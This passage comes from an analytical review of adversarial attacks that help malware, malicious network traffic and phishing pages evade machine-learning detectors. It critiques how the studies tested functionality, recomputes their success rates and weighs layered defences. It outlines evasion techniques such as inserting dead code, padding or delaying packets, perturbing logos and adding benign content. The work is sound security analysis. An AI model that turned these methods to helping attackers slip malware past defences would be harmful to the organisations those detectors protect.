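| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

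Pierazzi's original code produced only four apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin. Scano and colleagues contacted Pierazzi's team, tried several combinations of tool versions, and traced the failure to the never-true condition that guards the copied code. The condition had compiled into a form that the copying tool could not handle. After they changed it, all 100 apps built and installed, and the attack evaded both detectors every time, but these results alone don't show that the apps still worked.

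None of those apps ran, because the copying tool had added malformed pieces of code that Android rejected when the app started. Scano and colleagues wrote a second fix that removed the unnecessary pieces, and every app then started. They report in their table that 32 of 50 apps kept their traces, but they give the number as 38 in the text. DroidBreaker leads by 14 apps if the table is correct, or by 8 if the text is.

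Even with both fixes, some apps no longer made all their original calls, although the attack had only added code that never runs. Scano and colleagues suspect that the conditions inserted with it, which do run, affect the rest of the program, but they don't demonstrate this. Without a control, some of these failures could also be chance. DroidBreaker's result is a rough substitute for the missing control. Its apps went through the same test on the same phone, and only 4 of 50 failed, so random variation alone is unlikely to explain 18 failures for Pierazzi's attack or 22 for AdvDroidZero.

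ADE did worse than the 8 in 50 in its row. It built no working files from the apps in the retest, and repairing it would have meant rewriting much of it, so Scano and colleagues instead tested altered apps that ADE's developers had released. These were presumably among its successes, yet 30 of the 50 crashed. In some, ADE had put text where the program could not store text; in others, it had renamed a component in one place but not in another. The 8 in 50 is evidence that ADE is unreliable, but it cannot be used to rank ADE precisely, because the other rows are based on different malicious apps.

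AdvDroidZero's failures came mostly from copied code that referred to missing parts or tried to use parts it had no permission to access.

DroidBreaker preserved the traces of 46 of the 50 apps, both with access to the detector's internals and when it could only submit apps. Scano and colleagues attribute two of the four failures to tamper protection, since these apps broke even when unpacked and rebuilt without edits. In the other two, the recording tool could not reconstruct the full trace. The researchers consider all four unrelated to the attack. The second pair may have worked, but the first two are real failures, because tamper protection stops any attacker who has to rebuild an app, whatever the edits were.

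DroidBreaker probably leads because it changes less of each app. In the white-box experiment, it modified 8.6 components per app on average and made the file 0.17% larger, while Pierazzi's attack modified 913.5 components and made the file 24% larger. DroidBreaker also tries out its possible edits on each app in advance and discards those that break the build, so its 100 out of 100 in the first column follows from the design. The 46 out of 50 is a real test of the attack, because DroidBreaker doesn't screen its edits for problems that appear only when the app runs.

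With only 50 apps, the 95% confidence interval runs from 81% to 97% for a result of 46 out of 50, and from 42% to 69% for 28 out of 50. DroidBreaker is clearly ahead of AdvDroidZero, but the sample is too small to rank AdvDroidZero against the repaired version of Pierazzi's attack.

### Correcting the success rate

AdvDroidZero's 28 out of 50 is the 56% behind the estimate, mentioned earlier, that 48% of its apps both evade Drebin and work. Multiplied by the evasion rate of 84%, it gives slightly less:

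0.84 × 0.56 = 0.47.

A functional rate of about 57% fits most of the paper's corrections for AdvDroidZero better than 56% does, so the team may have multiplied by an unrounded average over its two collections of apps. The one-point difference is harmless, but it is unclear how the researchers counted the apps that failed to build, which matters more.

Only 66 of AdvDroidZero's 100 apps passed the build and installation tests. If the random 50 had come from all 100, about 33 of them should have been usable. But 42 passed the log test, which is far too many to be luck. The 50 therefore seem to come from the 66 usable apps only, and the 56% leaves out the third that had already failed. If the 84% evasion rate includes apps that failed those first tests, the correction needs another factor:

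0.84 × 0.66 × 0.56 = 0.31.

Scano and colleagues don't say how they chose the 50, so the right figure could be 47% or 31%. The same problem is more visible in the row for Pierazzi's original code, where they report a build result of 4 out of 4 although the attack had attempted 100 apps.

The correction is small for DroidBreaker because every app in the sample built successfully. DroidBreaker evaded Drebin with 94% of apps, and 92% of its apps kept their traces, which gives a corrected evasion rate of 86%. The corrected rates against the other three detectors are between 87% and 92% on the same apps.

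On a newer collection, with test apps from 2020 to 2022, the gap between the two attacks is much wider, and most of it comes from the difference in evasion. After 40 queries, AdvDroidZero evaded Drebin with only 31% of apps (18% after the paper's correction), compared with 96% (88% after correction) for DroidBreaker. APIGraph, a detector designed to keep recognising malware as it evolves, resisted DroidBreaker best, but the attack still succeeded with 85% of apps (78% after correction). These rates are high for an attack whose apps were put through a serious functionality test. They also lend some support to the team's separate finding that commercial scanners flagged DroidBreaker's apps about half as often as the originals.

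### Two attacks on Windows detectors

*Tarallo* attacks behavioural detectors, which run a program in a sandbox and classify it by the sequence of system calls it makes. The attacker therefore has to change what the program does, or appears to do, without breaking its original function. The attack adds harmless calls and redirects some existing ones through the added code, but never removes a call.

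Variation between runs affects evasion here as well as function. If an attacker plans the added calls around one recorded run, the program may behave differently the next time, putting the calls in the wrong places. To address this, the researchers tried planning around the longest of several recorded runs and, separately, around all of them at once. They then ran each altered program five more times and measured the share of *runs* that the detector labelled benign.

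The headline success rate of up to 99% comes from the easiest setting, which allowed at most 5% extra calls and used programs that offered only a handful of calls to add. It is based on 73 runs, or roughly 15 programs. With up to 20% extra calls and no restriction on the programs, the rate was 57% for the plan based on the longest run and 75% for the plan based on all runs. Under the same 20% limit, the altered sequences by themselves had evaded the same detector in at least 97% of cases, so testing only sequences would have missed this drop.

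Counting runs also overstates the attacker's success. If every run had an independent 75% chance of evading detection, a program that had to run five times without being caught would succeed only about 24% of the time. In practice, some programs probably evade detection in nearly every run and others in few, but a rate per run doesn't show how many programs fall into each group.

The researchers also tested programs altered to evade the first detector on a second one that the attack had not used. Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded it, depending on the method and the threshold. A weakness of this test is that few companies would use the second detector at these thresholds. At the recommended setting, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it could not reliably recognise the original malware, so the researchers lowered the threshold until it wrongly flagged between 10% and 32.5% of harmless programs.

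*Tarallo* reports that 89% of altered programs kept their original behaviour. The researchers ran each program five times before the attack and five times after it. They counted the behaviour as kept if every call that appeared in all five original runs, with its parameters, also appeared in at least one altered run. They describe 89% as a lower bound because some of the failures may be due to chance. Earlier work on the same kind of attack reported that every altered program kept working, but did not use repeated runs.

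The rule can also pass malware that no longer works. Suppose malware reads saved passwords in four of its five original runs but finds the password file locked in the fifth. The rule requires only the actions common to all five runs, so it would miss an edit that breaks the password theft. And because the rule pools the altered runs, a program could pass by opening a file in one run and making a network connection in another, even if it never does both in the same run. Nobody has measured whether false passes are more common than false failures, so 89% is better read as an estimate than as a lower bound.

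*PhantomCall* (2026) attacks static detectors with malware the researchers collected in 2025. It adds small functions that have no effect and redirects some of the program's internal calls so that the added functions run too. This changes the map of which function calls which. Two of the three targets use that map. MalGraph combines it with the structure inside each function, and SAFE+GNN combines it with a description of each function. The third target, MalConv, reads raw bytes. The best version of the attack got 85% to 100% of the programs past the detectors, at thresholds that gave false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%.

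To test whether an altered program still worked, the researchers ran the original twice and the altered version once in a sandbox. They measured the distance between two runs as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's sequence of calls into the other's, divided by the length of the longer sequence. An altered program passed if its distance from the first original run was below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 99.5% of the originals would pass when their second run was compared with their first.

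| Detector | Evaded at 0.1% false positives | Function kept | Evaded at 1% false positives | Function kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 100% | 86% | 99% | 87% |
| MalGraph | 97% | 90% | 97% | 93% |
| SAFE+GNN | 97% | 94% | 85% | 97% |

The researchers tested function only on samples that had already evaded the detector, so here multiplying the two rates gives the share of all samples that evaded it and still worked. Against MalGraph at 1% false positives, for example, that share is about 90% (97% evasion times 93% preserved function).

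Unlike the Android retest, this test has a control, which compares runs of the same original program. Almost no originals fail it, so nearly all of the 147 failures among the 1,706 tested programs are real changes in behaviour. But the test is lenient because it uses a single threshold for a whole group of programs. In a group of 300, only one or two programs can lie above the 99.5% mark, so the threshold depends on the most erratic ones. If their runs differ by 0.4, a steady program could lose a third of its calls and still pass.

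The test also excludes programs that made fewer than 20 calls in either original sandbox run, to avoid counting inactive malware as preserved. Of the 559 programs that evaded MalConv at the stricter setting, only 211 qualified. The other 348 may still work, but there is no evidence either way.

*PhantomCall* leaves the contents of the original program almost untouched, but some programs still behave differently. Malware authors often append data to the end of a file, such as an encrypted second program, and have the malware read it from a fixed position. The attack inserts its new section in front of this data, which shifts the data further back in the file. The researchers examined 54 MalConv and MalGraph programs that stayed active but behaved differently after the edit, and 52 of them carried appended data. The data was identical in both versions. Most of these programs also import the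 functions needed to read their own file, so they were probably looking for the data in its old position. Adding content can therefore change how a program behaves, although many attacks that only add content assume it is safe.

### Who tests the attack

In all of these studies, the team that built the attack also wrote the functionality test, chose the malware and decided what counted as a pass. The definitions differ enough that nobody should rank the attacks by their percentages:

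| Study | Runs of the original | Runs of the altered version | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scano and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Every monitored function that the original called appears again, without a fatal error |
| *Tarallo* | 5 | 5 | Every call common to all original runs appears in some altered run |
| *PhantomCall* | 2 | 1 | The sequence of calls stays within a distance set for the group |

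*LLMalMorph* (2025), which uses language models to rewrite malware source code, uses another definition: a variant counts as preserved if it keeps the original order of calls, with any number of extra calls in between, subject to a threshold of 0.96. The researchers chose this threshold after comparing variants with their originals in a sandbox, and the study covers ten malware samples. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results may be reasonable, but the reader can't tell what the functional rate would have been at 0.90 or 0.99.

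There is no direct evidence that this biases the figures, since no outside team has repeated the tests of DroidBreaker, *Tarallo* or *PhantomCall*. But the retest does show how far a result can fall when someone else checks it. Scano and colleagues list installation and launch among the checks in Pierazzi's original evaluation, yet no app from that attack ran on their phone until they had repaired it twice. Differences in the tools and the version of Android may be part of the reason. If so, this is a problem for attackers too, since they don't choose the victim's phone.

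But Scano and colleagues are not neutral either. They could debug DroidBreaker on the test phone, whereas the older attacks had never been run on it. They also attribute their rivals' failures to flaws in the attacks, but describe their own as unrelated to the attack. In their favour, they count their own four failures in the total, and their second repair raised a competitor's score from 0 to 32. Bias could explain some of the gap between 92% and 56%, but I would be surprised if it explained most of it.

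The choice of malware probably matters more. Scano and colleagues excluded packed apps, partly to avoid crashes unrelated to the attacks. *PhantomCall* also excluded packed programs, programs above certain sizes, and programs without a suitable call to redirect. *Tarallo*'s evasion tests left out malware that made fewer than 15 calls. These exclusions have sensible technical reasons, but together they mean that the results describe malware that is easy to edit and observe. An attacker with a packed program or a tamper-protected app should expect to do worse, unless they have the source code and can make the changes before packing.

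An independent test would be run by a team that has no attack of its own to promote. The team would give every attack the same malware and count every attempted sample, including those that fail to build. For each sample, it would record both whether the altered version evades detection and whether it works, so that it could count the samples that do both instead of multiplying averages from different groups. It would fix the pass rule before seeing any results, then run the original, a copy rebuilt without edits, and the altered version several times each. The rebuilt copy would help separate damage caused by the tools from damage caused by the attack. The team would also need to check whether the malware still does its intended harm. For a password stealer, it could plant a false password on the test phone and check whether the password arrives at a server the team controls.

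Ten phones could finish testing the first attack in 32 hours. Five four-minute runs of each version take an hour per app, and distinguishing a functional rate of 92% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence takes about 320 apps per attack. Getting the altered programs is harder. *PhantomCall* understandably keeps its altered programs private and promises to release code and a list of the original samples instead. An outside team would have to regenerate the altered programs from the code, the step at which ADE failed.

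## Laboratory tests with network traffic and phishing pages

A researcher can run an altered program and watch what it does. Altered traffic has an effect only on the machine that receives it, and the effect an attacker needs depends on the attack. A flood of requests must arrive fast enough to overwhelm a server. A slow denial-of-service attack, which ties a server up with requests that never finish, must stay slow. An SQL injection, which hides a database command in the input to a website, works at almost any speed if the command arrives intact. *PLAA*, whose attack builds traffic one packet at a time, lists what each kind of attack has to keep:

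| Attack | Rate | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Slow denial of service | Low | Essential parts of an unfinished request |
| Fast denial of service | High | Fixed |
| Password guessing | High | Fixed |
| SQL injection | No strict requirement | Fixed |

The usual edits are to delay packets or pad them with extra bytes, and either can defeat the attack's purpose. A flood slowed until it resembles ordinary browsing no longer overwhelms its target. Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, note that delaying an internet phone call's packets may make it look like web browsing but would make conversation impossible. Padding uses up network capacity. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, sent padded traffic over an emulated network and lost no packets while the link had spare capacity, but packets were lost once the padding pushed demand above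 the link's capacity.

### Half a conversation and its arithmetic

The attacker controls only one side of a flow, and the target determines the number, size and timing of the packets it sends back. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) therefore treats features of the replies as outside the attacker's control. An attacker can influence these features, since a different request may bring a different reply, but can't set them to chosen values.

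Wu and colleagues allow the attacker only to add bytes and delay, even to its own packets, because shrinking a packet can disturb the connection and a relay can't forward a packet before it arrives.

The features also depend on one another. Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes and lasts 2 seconds. A gradient attack finds that a longer duration would lower the malicious score, so it changes the duration to 4 seconds and leaves the other numbers alone:

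| | Duration | Packets | Bytes | Packets per second | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flow | 2 s | 10 | 5,000 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Edited vector | 4 s | 10 | 5,000 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Real flow with delays | 4 s | 10 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 1,250 |
| Real flow with delays and 10 more packets | 4 s | 20 | 10,000 | 5 | 2,500 |

The edited vector records 10 packets, but five packets a second for 4 seconds makes 20, so no real flow could have these values. If the attacker actually delays the packets, the packet and byte rates fall by half, and the average gap between packets rises from 0.22 to 0.44 seconds. Adding ten packets of average size restores both rates but doubles the packet and byte counts. Any of these side effects could raise the score again.

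Other feature vectors describe a possible flow that this attacker can't produce. For example, a flow that lasts 1 second at 5 packets per second has 5 packets. The original flow has ten, and an attacker who can only delay and add packets can't remove any.

### Turning edited features into packets

An early approach was to make the attack follow such rules while editing the features. Zolbayar (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, trained a generator to produce flow features that obey the constraints of network traffic. In tests on feature vectors rather than packets, it evaded two neural-network detectors on average 99% of the time with full knowledge of the target, 85% in a black-box setting and 70% in a more restricted one.

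Jin and Apostolaki search for the packets themselves. Their tool, PANTS, first runs an ordinary gradient attack on the features, or a gradient-free one if the model has no usable gradient. It then ranks the features by how far the attack moved them and passes the top one to a logic solver, which looks for packet sizes and times that produce the desired feature and obey the limits on the attacker. PANTS adds the next feature if the solver succeeds, and otherwise drops the current one and tries another. Finally, it recomputes the features from the packets it found and checks that the classifier misclassifies them.

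For a three-packet flow in which the attacker sends the first and third packets, the limits might be:

- added delays and added bytes are zero or more, and only for packets 1 and 3;
- no packet exceeds 1,500 bytes;
- the added delays total at most 20% of the original duration.

These rules don't allow an average gap that would need a 30% longer flow, so PANTS drops that change to the features and keeps the ones it can achieve. This works because an attack rarely needs all of its changes.

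The team tested PANTS on classifiers that detect VPN connections, identify mobile apps or estimate the quality of video calls. One simulated attacker controlled an end of the connection and could delay packets, pad up to a fifth of them and insert up to 20 more. Another sat on the route and could only delay packets. Across all the models and both attackers, PANTS had a median success rate of 35.31%, compared with 19.57% and 10.31% for two earlier attacks under the same limits. Success rates varied widely, and with control of one end, PANTS fooled one transformer model on 99.80% of flows.

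None of these targets detects intrusions, and PANTS had full access to them. The 20% limit on delay is a substitute for testing whether a call still works. It keeps the delay small, but this is weaker evidence than showing that two people could still follow the call.

Realisability also matters to defenders. Jin and Apostolaki found that training a classifier on altered vectors, without checking that real traffic could produce them, made it less accurate on ordinary traffic and not much harder to fool. They report that training on PANTS's packet sequences instead improved robustness by 52.7% without reducing accuracy.

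### An evasion that disappears when saved

PANDA, an earlier attack, encodes 235 packets as a black-and-white image with one row of bits per packet. It then uses an image attack to change the bits that record the time between packets. Each row can be decoded back into a packet, so PANDA seems to avoid the problem of mapping features back to packets.

Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, saved the altered traffic as an ordinary capture file and read it back. The score returned almost to its original, malicious value, because a capture file stores times in whole microseconds and each packet must come after the one before, so saving the traffic undid much of the change. At the step size the researchers used, the image attack could also turn a timing bit of 0 or 1 into 0.5, which no real timestamp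 can contain.

This makes the paper's own defence harder to judge. One of its two detectors caught 99.7% of altered samples, but those samples existed only in memory. The other caught 98.6% after the samples were saved, but by then the traffic had lost most of its disguise, and the original detector would probably have flagged much of it anyway. The attacker in these tests also didn't know that either of the two added detectors existed.

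Queues and routers change the timing of traffic more than saving it to a file does, so an attack that depends on timing exact to the microsecond would probably fail when sent across a network.

### Sending real packets

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, actually sent altered packets over a network. Their attack, NetMasquerade, learns from public recordings what ordinary traffic looks like. It makes up to ten changes to a malicious flow, each of which either alters the timing of a packet or inserts a dummy packet that the receiver should discard, and it leaves the original contents unchanged. The only feedback the attack receives is whether the traffic gets through.

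The researchers replayed 12 kinds of recorded attack, including scans, floods, botnet traffic and spam, against six detectors. They also tried two blind methods, which made the same number of changes at random:

| Detector | Random timing | Random timing and added packets | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 11% | 52% | 99% |
| FlowLens | 18% | 53% | 97% |
| NetBeacon | 19% | 39% | 98% |
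| Recurrent neural network | 13% | 45% | 98% |
| Flow features with a simple neural network | 22% | 50% | 96% |
| Kitsune | 12% | 42% | 92% |

The text of the paper gives 99.1% for Kitsune, but the reported overall average of 96.65% fits only the 92% in its results table.

These rates count every malicious flow that went undetected, including any that the detector would have missed without the changes. Such flows can't explain much of the result, since random timing alone got fewer than 1% of flows through in many cases. The detection threshold is a bigger obstacle to comparison, because Liu and colleagues chose the one that best balanced precision against missed attacks on validation data. A company with a strict limit on false alarms would probably use a different one.

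The researchers tested whether the altered attacks still worked much less thoroughly than they tested whether the attacks evaded detection. For two kinds of flood, they compared the bandwidth before and after the changes and found almost no difference. For attacks that depend on their contents, they relied on the contents being unchanged. Both are reasonable grounds for expecting the attacks to work, but replaying a flood at full bandwidth doesn't show that a server would have gone down, and unchanged spam may still arrive too late or in a broken connection. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) describes a more specific test for attacks on a car's internal network. The test compares the shape of the original and altered signals to judge whether the attack would still have its intended effect on the vehicle.

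Attacks that use real packets don't always have high success rates. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) describes a classic problem-space attack on traffic, which searches for packets whose features resemble a chosen benign pattern. When Liu and colleagues retested it without giving it the target's method of computing features, it got 27% to 58% of flows past the five detectors. *PLAA* reports an average evasion rate of 92.78%, with its rules about rate and content built into the reward that guides the attack. Those rules keep the attack from drifting into harmless traffic, but the attack's own designers wrote the test it satisfies.

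### Is a random change enough?

Random timing with a few added packets evaded detection for roughly 40% to 50% of flows, with no knowledge of the detector and no feedback. That might be enough for someone scanning thousands of machines, but someone who needs one particular connection to go unnoticed has only about an even chance. Success also varied widely between attacks. Against FlowLens, the method hid 98% of one kind of scan and 12% of another.

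elShehaby and Matrawy also consider blind changes the most practical route. They describe an attack by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi that adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to a packet, which anyone who controls an infected computer could do. But some changes of this kind have no measurable effect, and others make the traffic easier to detect. An attacker without feedback can't tell which has happened.

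### Packets that haven't arrived yet

Most experiments give the attacker a complete recording of a flow to edit, but someone disguising live traffic has to send each packet without knowing the next one. Wu and colleagues measured the difference. They wanted to make a blocked application's traffic look like that of a specific permitted one, so that a censor who examines the first 30 packets would let it pass.

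NetGuise succeeded 82.0% of the time on one dataset and 81.8% on another when it could see all 30 packets in advance. When it could see only the packets sent so far, the rates fell to 33.2% and 5.6%, so the second dataset was much harder only under this restriction.

A censorship tool has an advantage over most intruders because it can have a helper beyond the censor, which lets it shape traffic in both directions. But NetGuise must imitate one chosen application, whereas an intruder's traffic can resemble anything harmless. An intruder who runs a fixed script also knows every packet they plan to send, though not the replies, so the drop is most relevant to attacks that respond to the target as they go, such as a person typing commands on a stolen account.

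### The case that these attacks are impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy first argued in 2023 that evasion of network detectors is impractical, and they have kept that conclusion in their 2026 revision. An outsider can't edit the feature vector, doesn't know which features the detector uses, and receives no verdict from it, since the alerts go to the security team. An attack that trains a substitute model needs suitable data, and they criticise one botnet attack for assuming that the attacker has half of the target's training set. If the attacker can already log in to the detector and read its output, they add, the company has a worse problem than adversarial examples.

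Liu and colleagues dispute the point about feedback because their target drops malicious traffic instead of only raising an alert. An attacker can then send imitation traffic to a host behind the detector and see whether a reply comes back. The amount of feedback depends on the installation, since a detector that watches a copy of the traffic reveals little, while one that blocks connections reveals something every time it acts. elShehaby and Matrawy do accept indirect observation as one of three routes with some practical promise, alongside blind changes and substitute models, though they expect the signals to be noisy and slow to collect.

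Their other argument is that real detectors change. To test it, they trained three intrusion detectors on a public dataset recorded in 2018 and retrained them each day on a mixture of old and new data. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the first day's model, altered the feature vectors, and then tried them on that model and on its successors. The following results are for projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats small gradient steps:

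| Detector | Attacks caught before alteration | Same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 100% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Linear classifier | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92% | 97% | 98% |

Retraining helped, even though none of the new training data included altered examples. But the recovery was less complete than the paper's headline accuracy figures suggest. The simple neural network still missed 14% of malicious flows after two retrainings, more than it missed after one. The convolutional network had lost little of its ability to detect malicious flows, because the attack mainly made it raise false alarms. On the first day, 45% of its alerts were wrong, but it still caught 92% of the malicious flows.

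The linear classifier returned to exactly its original performance, perhaps partly because of the dataset, whose creators staged different attacks on different days. A day of new data could therefore change the model more than a day of ordinary office traffic would.

elShehaby and Matrawy chose an all-knowing attacker on the reasoning that a defence which works against the strongest attack should also work against weaker ones. That doesn't follow here. As they explain themselves, samples altered with gradients tend to lie close to the model's boundary between malicious and benign, so a small movement of the boundary can expose them. An attacker who imitates ordinary traffic more broadly depends less on the boundary's exact position. They also acknowledge that retraining would probably not affect blind changes, which never used the old model in the first place.

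Daily retraining is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who can get fresh information than to one who can't. After about 75 hours of preparation on public traffic, NetMasquerade usually needed an hour of feedback to adapt to a target, so a fast attacker could adapt and still have most of the day before the next update. Wu and colleagues ran four rounds in which both the censor and NetGuise retrained, and NetGuise still succeeded 43.5% of the time, though in the easier setting where it could see all 30 packets in advance.

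### A defence measured against gradients

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) compares about 2,200 configurations of neural-network detectors and finds that small ones were usually harder to fool. Its preferred model has one hidden layer and uses 30 of the 123 available features. Under the strongest attack setting, fewer than 30% of altered vectors fooled this model. Attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against deeper models that used all the features and had trained on adversarial examples, and almost every time against some of them. However, if gradient attacks on network detectors are impractical, resistance to them is a poor guide to safety.

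Part of this robustness may be an artefact. The preferred model uses ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The gradient there is also zero, so it gives no direction for the attack to follow. The researchers attribute much of ReLU's advantage to this effect, known as gradient masking. But gradient masking doesn't necessarily remove evasions, and an attack that doesn't use gradients might still find one. Examples include NetMasquerade, which requires only feedback on whether traffic got through, and random changes, which can be made without any feedback.

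The finding about features is more useful, because each feature that an attacker can control offers another possible way to evade detection. Using a short list of features that are harder for the attacker to control, such as one that favours the target's replies over the sender's timing, should also help against real packets. Wu and colleagues similarly found that evasion fell substantially when the classifier relied less on features that the sender could directly manipulate, or when it used data from more of the connection.

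### Phishing pages

A phishing page has to deceive a person rather than satisfy the numerical constraints of a network protocol. It must load in the victim's browser, look like the brand it imitates, and persuade the victim to type a password, which must then reach the attacker. An experiment that only submits the page to a detector doesn't test any of these requirements.

An edit that helps a phishing page evade a detector can still lower the attacker's overall success rate. Suppose an edit raises the share of pages that pass the detector from 40% to 80%, but makes the page look so odd that 4% of visitors enter a password instead of 10%. The attacker's success rate then falls from 4% of intended victims to 3.2%.

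Many edits avoid this problem because they change parts of a page's source code that the browser doesn't display. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) compared changes made to the website itself with changes made later, inside the detector's processing. It focused on edits easy enough that a real phisher might bother to make them. These worsened detection by 3% to 10%, though some detectors weren't measurably affected. The effects are modest compared with the rates above for traffic, but a phisher may still find the edits worthwhile because they take so little effort.

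Attackers have fewer ways to evade visual detectors with invisible edits. Some of these detectors look for a known company's logo on a page that doesn't belong to the company, so the attacker has to alter something the visitor will see. Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Logo-Based Phishing Website Detectors with Adversarial Perturbations*, made small changes to logos that evaded such models up to 95% of the time. Participants in their user studies didn't notice significant differences between the altered logos and the originals. Changing a logo would not help against a detector such as PhishLang, which applies a language model to the page's source code.

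Noticing a difference between two logos is also a different task from recognising a fraudulent page. *"Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?"* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people recognise fraudulent pages, using 470 participants in two studies. Some of the pages came from the researchers' own attack, and others had evaded a company's detector in practice. Most altered pages fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did, but spelling mistakes made people more suspicious. People often didn't notice a replaced background, even though it is a much larger visual change. The size of a change in pixels is therefore a poor measure of whether a page will still fool people.

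Participants who said they visited a brand's website often were worse at spotting fake versions of it, perhaps because they were overconfident. The studies probably understate how often an altered page would fool someone during a working day, because judging pages when asked whether they are real is easier than staying alert without being asked.

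## Experiments with several layers and with monitored queries

Most of the experiments so far put a single detector between the attacker and the target. Security products usually have several detectors, and how hard these are to evade depends on how the product combines their verdicts and whether they fail on the same inputs.

### Sequence, vote and routing

Windows antivirus products appear to run their layers in sequence. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, infer the usual order from vendors' documents. Signature checks come first because they take only hundredths of a second. A static model follows. The last layer runs the program in a sandbox or a Windows emulator and analyses its behaviour, which takes several seconds. The first alarm ends the analysis, so an attacker has to get past every layer.

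In a vote, several models classify the same input and the majority label is used, so an attacker only has to fool more than half of them. A third design sends each input to a scanner built for its type, as Gmail does according to Nasr and colleagues. The attacker then has to fool only that scanner, or get the file sent to the wrong one.

An attack success rate against one model doesn't give the rate against any of these combinations. Suppose an attacker alters 100 files, and models A, B and C each miss 40 of them. Multiplying the rates for A and B suggests that 16 files get past both, but the real number depends on which files each model misses:

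| Files that the models miss | Pass A and B in sequence | Win a majority vote of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Different files, as far as possible | 0 | 20 |
| Unrelated files | 16 | 35 |
| The same 40 files | 40 | 40 |
| 60 files, each missed by exactly two models | 20 | 60 |

In the last row, the vote is easier to evade than any of its members. Zhang and colleagues tested whether combining models helps in practice, using 12 detectors and 15 attacks on five datasets of network traffic, malware and spam. Combined models were not reliably more robust than single ones, and an attack that adapted to the combination easily defeated simple defences. The team's training method, which tunes the weight given to each type of attack, resisted the adaptive attacks in their tests.

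### A pipeline with one layer removed at a time

*SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) builds a sequential pipeline from public parts. It starts with about 2,700 signatures, followed by the raw-byte model MalConv and a decision-tree model that uses hand-made file features. The last layer is Nebula, a model that takes an emulator's report of what the program did as input. The pipeline has no human analyst.

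Its results on unaltered malware already show that the layers tend to miss the same files. On a set of 17,500 malicious files, the signatures missed 66%, MalConv 26%, the decision trees 25% and Nebula 59%. If these failures were independent, all four layers would miss about 2.5% of the files, but the pipeline missed 11%. The false alarms hardly overlapped, since the four layers' false positive rates add up to 6.8% and the pipeline's own rate was 6.4%.

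For the attack, the researchers took 1,000 malicious files that the decision trees had detected and inserted content from harmless programs, with up to 100 queries per file. After that, 388 files evaded the trees. The researchers then submitted these 388 to the pipeline and to versions of it with a layer missing:

| Layers in place | Altered files detected |
|---|---|
| All | 86% |
| All except Nebula | 76% |
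| All except signatures | 71% |
| Nebula only | 45% |

The attack therefore succeeded on 39% of files against one model but on only about 5% (54 of the 1,000) against the whole pipeline. An attack that only appended content did slightly better, at about 6%.

Here the behaviour layer's failures were nearly independent of the other layers' failures. Nebula missed 55% of the altered files and the rest of the pipeline missed 24%. If these failures were independent, the full pipeline would miss about 13%, and it missed 14%. One likely reason is that many of Nebula's misses were emulator crashes, which have little to do with what lets a file evade a static model. The pipeline treats a file that crashes the emulator as harmless. Treating it as malicious would raise detection of the altered files from 86% to 93%, but also raise the false positive rate on ordinary files from 6.4% to 26%.

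Even a false positive rate of 6.4% is high, which makes the benefit of layering hard to judge. The decision trees alone had a false positive rate of 0.3% when the 388 files evaded them. When their thresholds were set to allow about as many false alarms as the pipeline, the trees caught 95% of ordinary malware and the pipeline caught 92%. The published comparison doesn't show how well the trees detected the altered files at those thresholds, so some of the pipeline's apparent robustness may come from tolerating more false alarms rather than from having several layers.

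### Disguises that trigger another layer

Signatures contributed more than emulation to stopping this attack, partly because the disguise itself triggered them. Twenty files that had matched no signature before the attack matched one afterwards. In some, a piece of metadata that normally appears once appeared many times. In others, the harmless programs that supplied the content had used tools that malware authors also favour, and one supposedly harmless program may have been malware. Some files also stopped matching signatures, because certain signatures apply only to files below a given size and the attack had made the files larger.

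Disguising malware more heavily can also make it easier to detect. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, combined signatures with a static model, without a behaviour layer. When they inserted 10 or 20 blocks of content from harmless programs, detection fell or stayed about the same. With 30 or 50 blocks it rose, because the larger selections included a program whose fragments triggered a signature. The complete program doesn't trigger it because the signature's author had added an exception for it, so an attacker who checked the source programs beforehand would have found nothing wrong. But the signatures also flagged about 0.9% of harmless files, and unlike a model they have no threshold that the defender can raise to reduce false alarms.

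Pierazzi and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier attack on Windows malware detectors. The attack's edits left traces that ordinary program analysis could find without machine learning, so its success against the model was weak evidence that it would succeed against a product.

### Attackers who know some of the layers

The signatures' usefulness depends on whether the attacker can read them, and vendors often install them on the customer's machine. Ponte and colleagues tested this in 2026 with OBELISK, a successor to SLIFER. It has 236 signatures, a list of known harmless files, a decision-tree model and a newly trained version of Nebula. They removed every signature that had raised a false alarm on the training data, then altered 700 malicious files to simulate four attackers, who knew neither, one or both of the first two layers.

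In the standard version of OBELISK, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks by attackers who didn't know the signatures, and about 25% of attacks by those who did. The later layers could still catch some of the attacks that got past the signatures.

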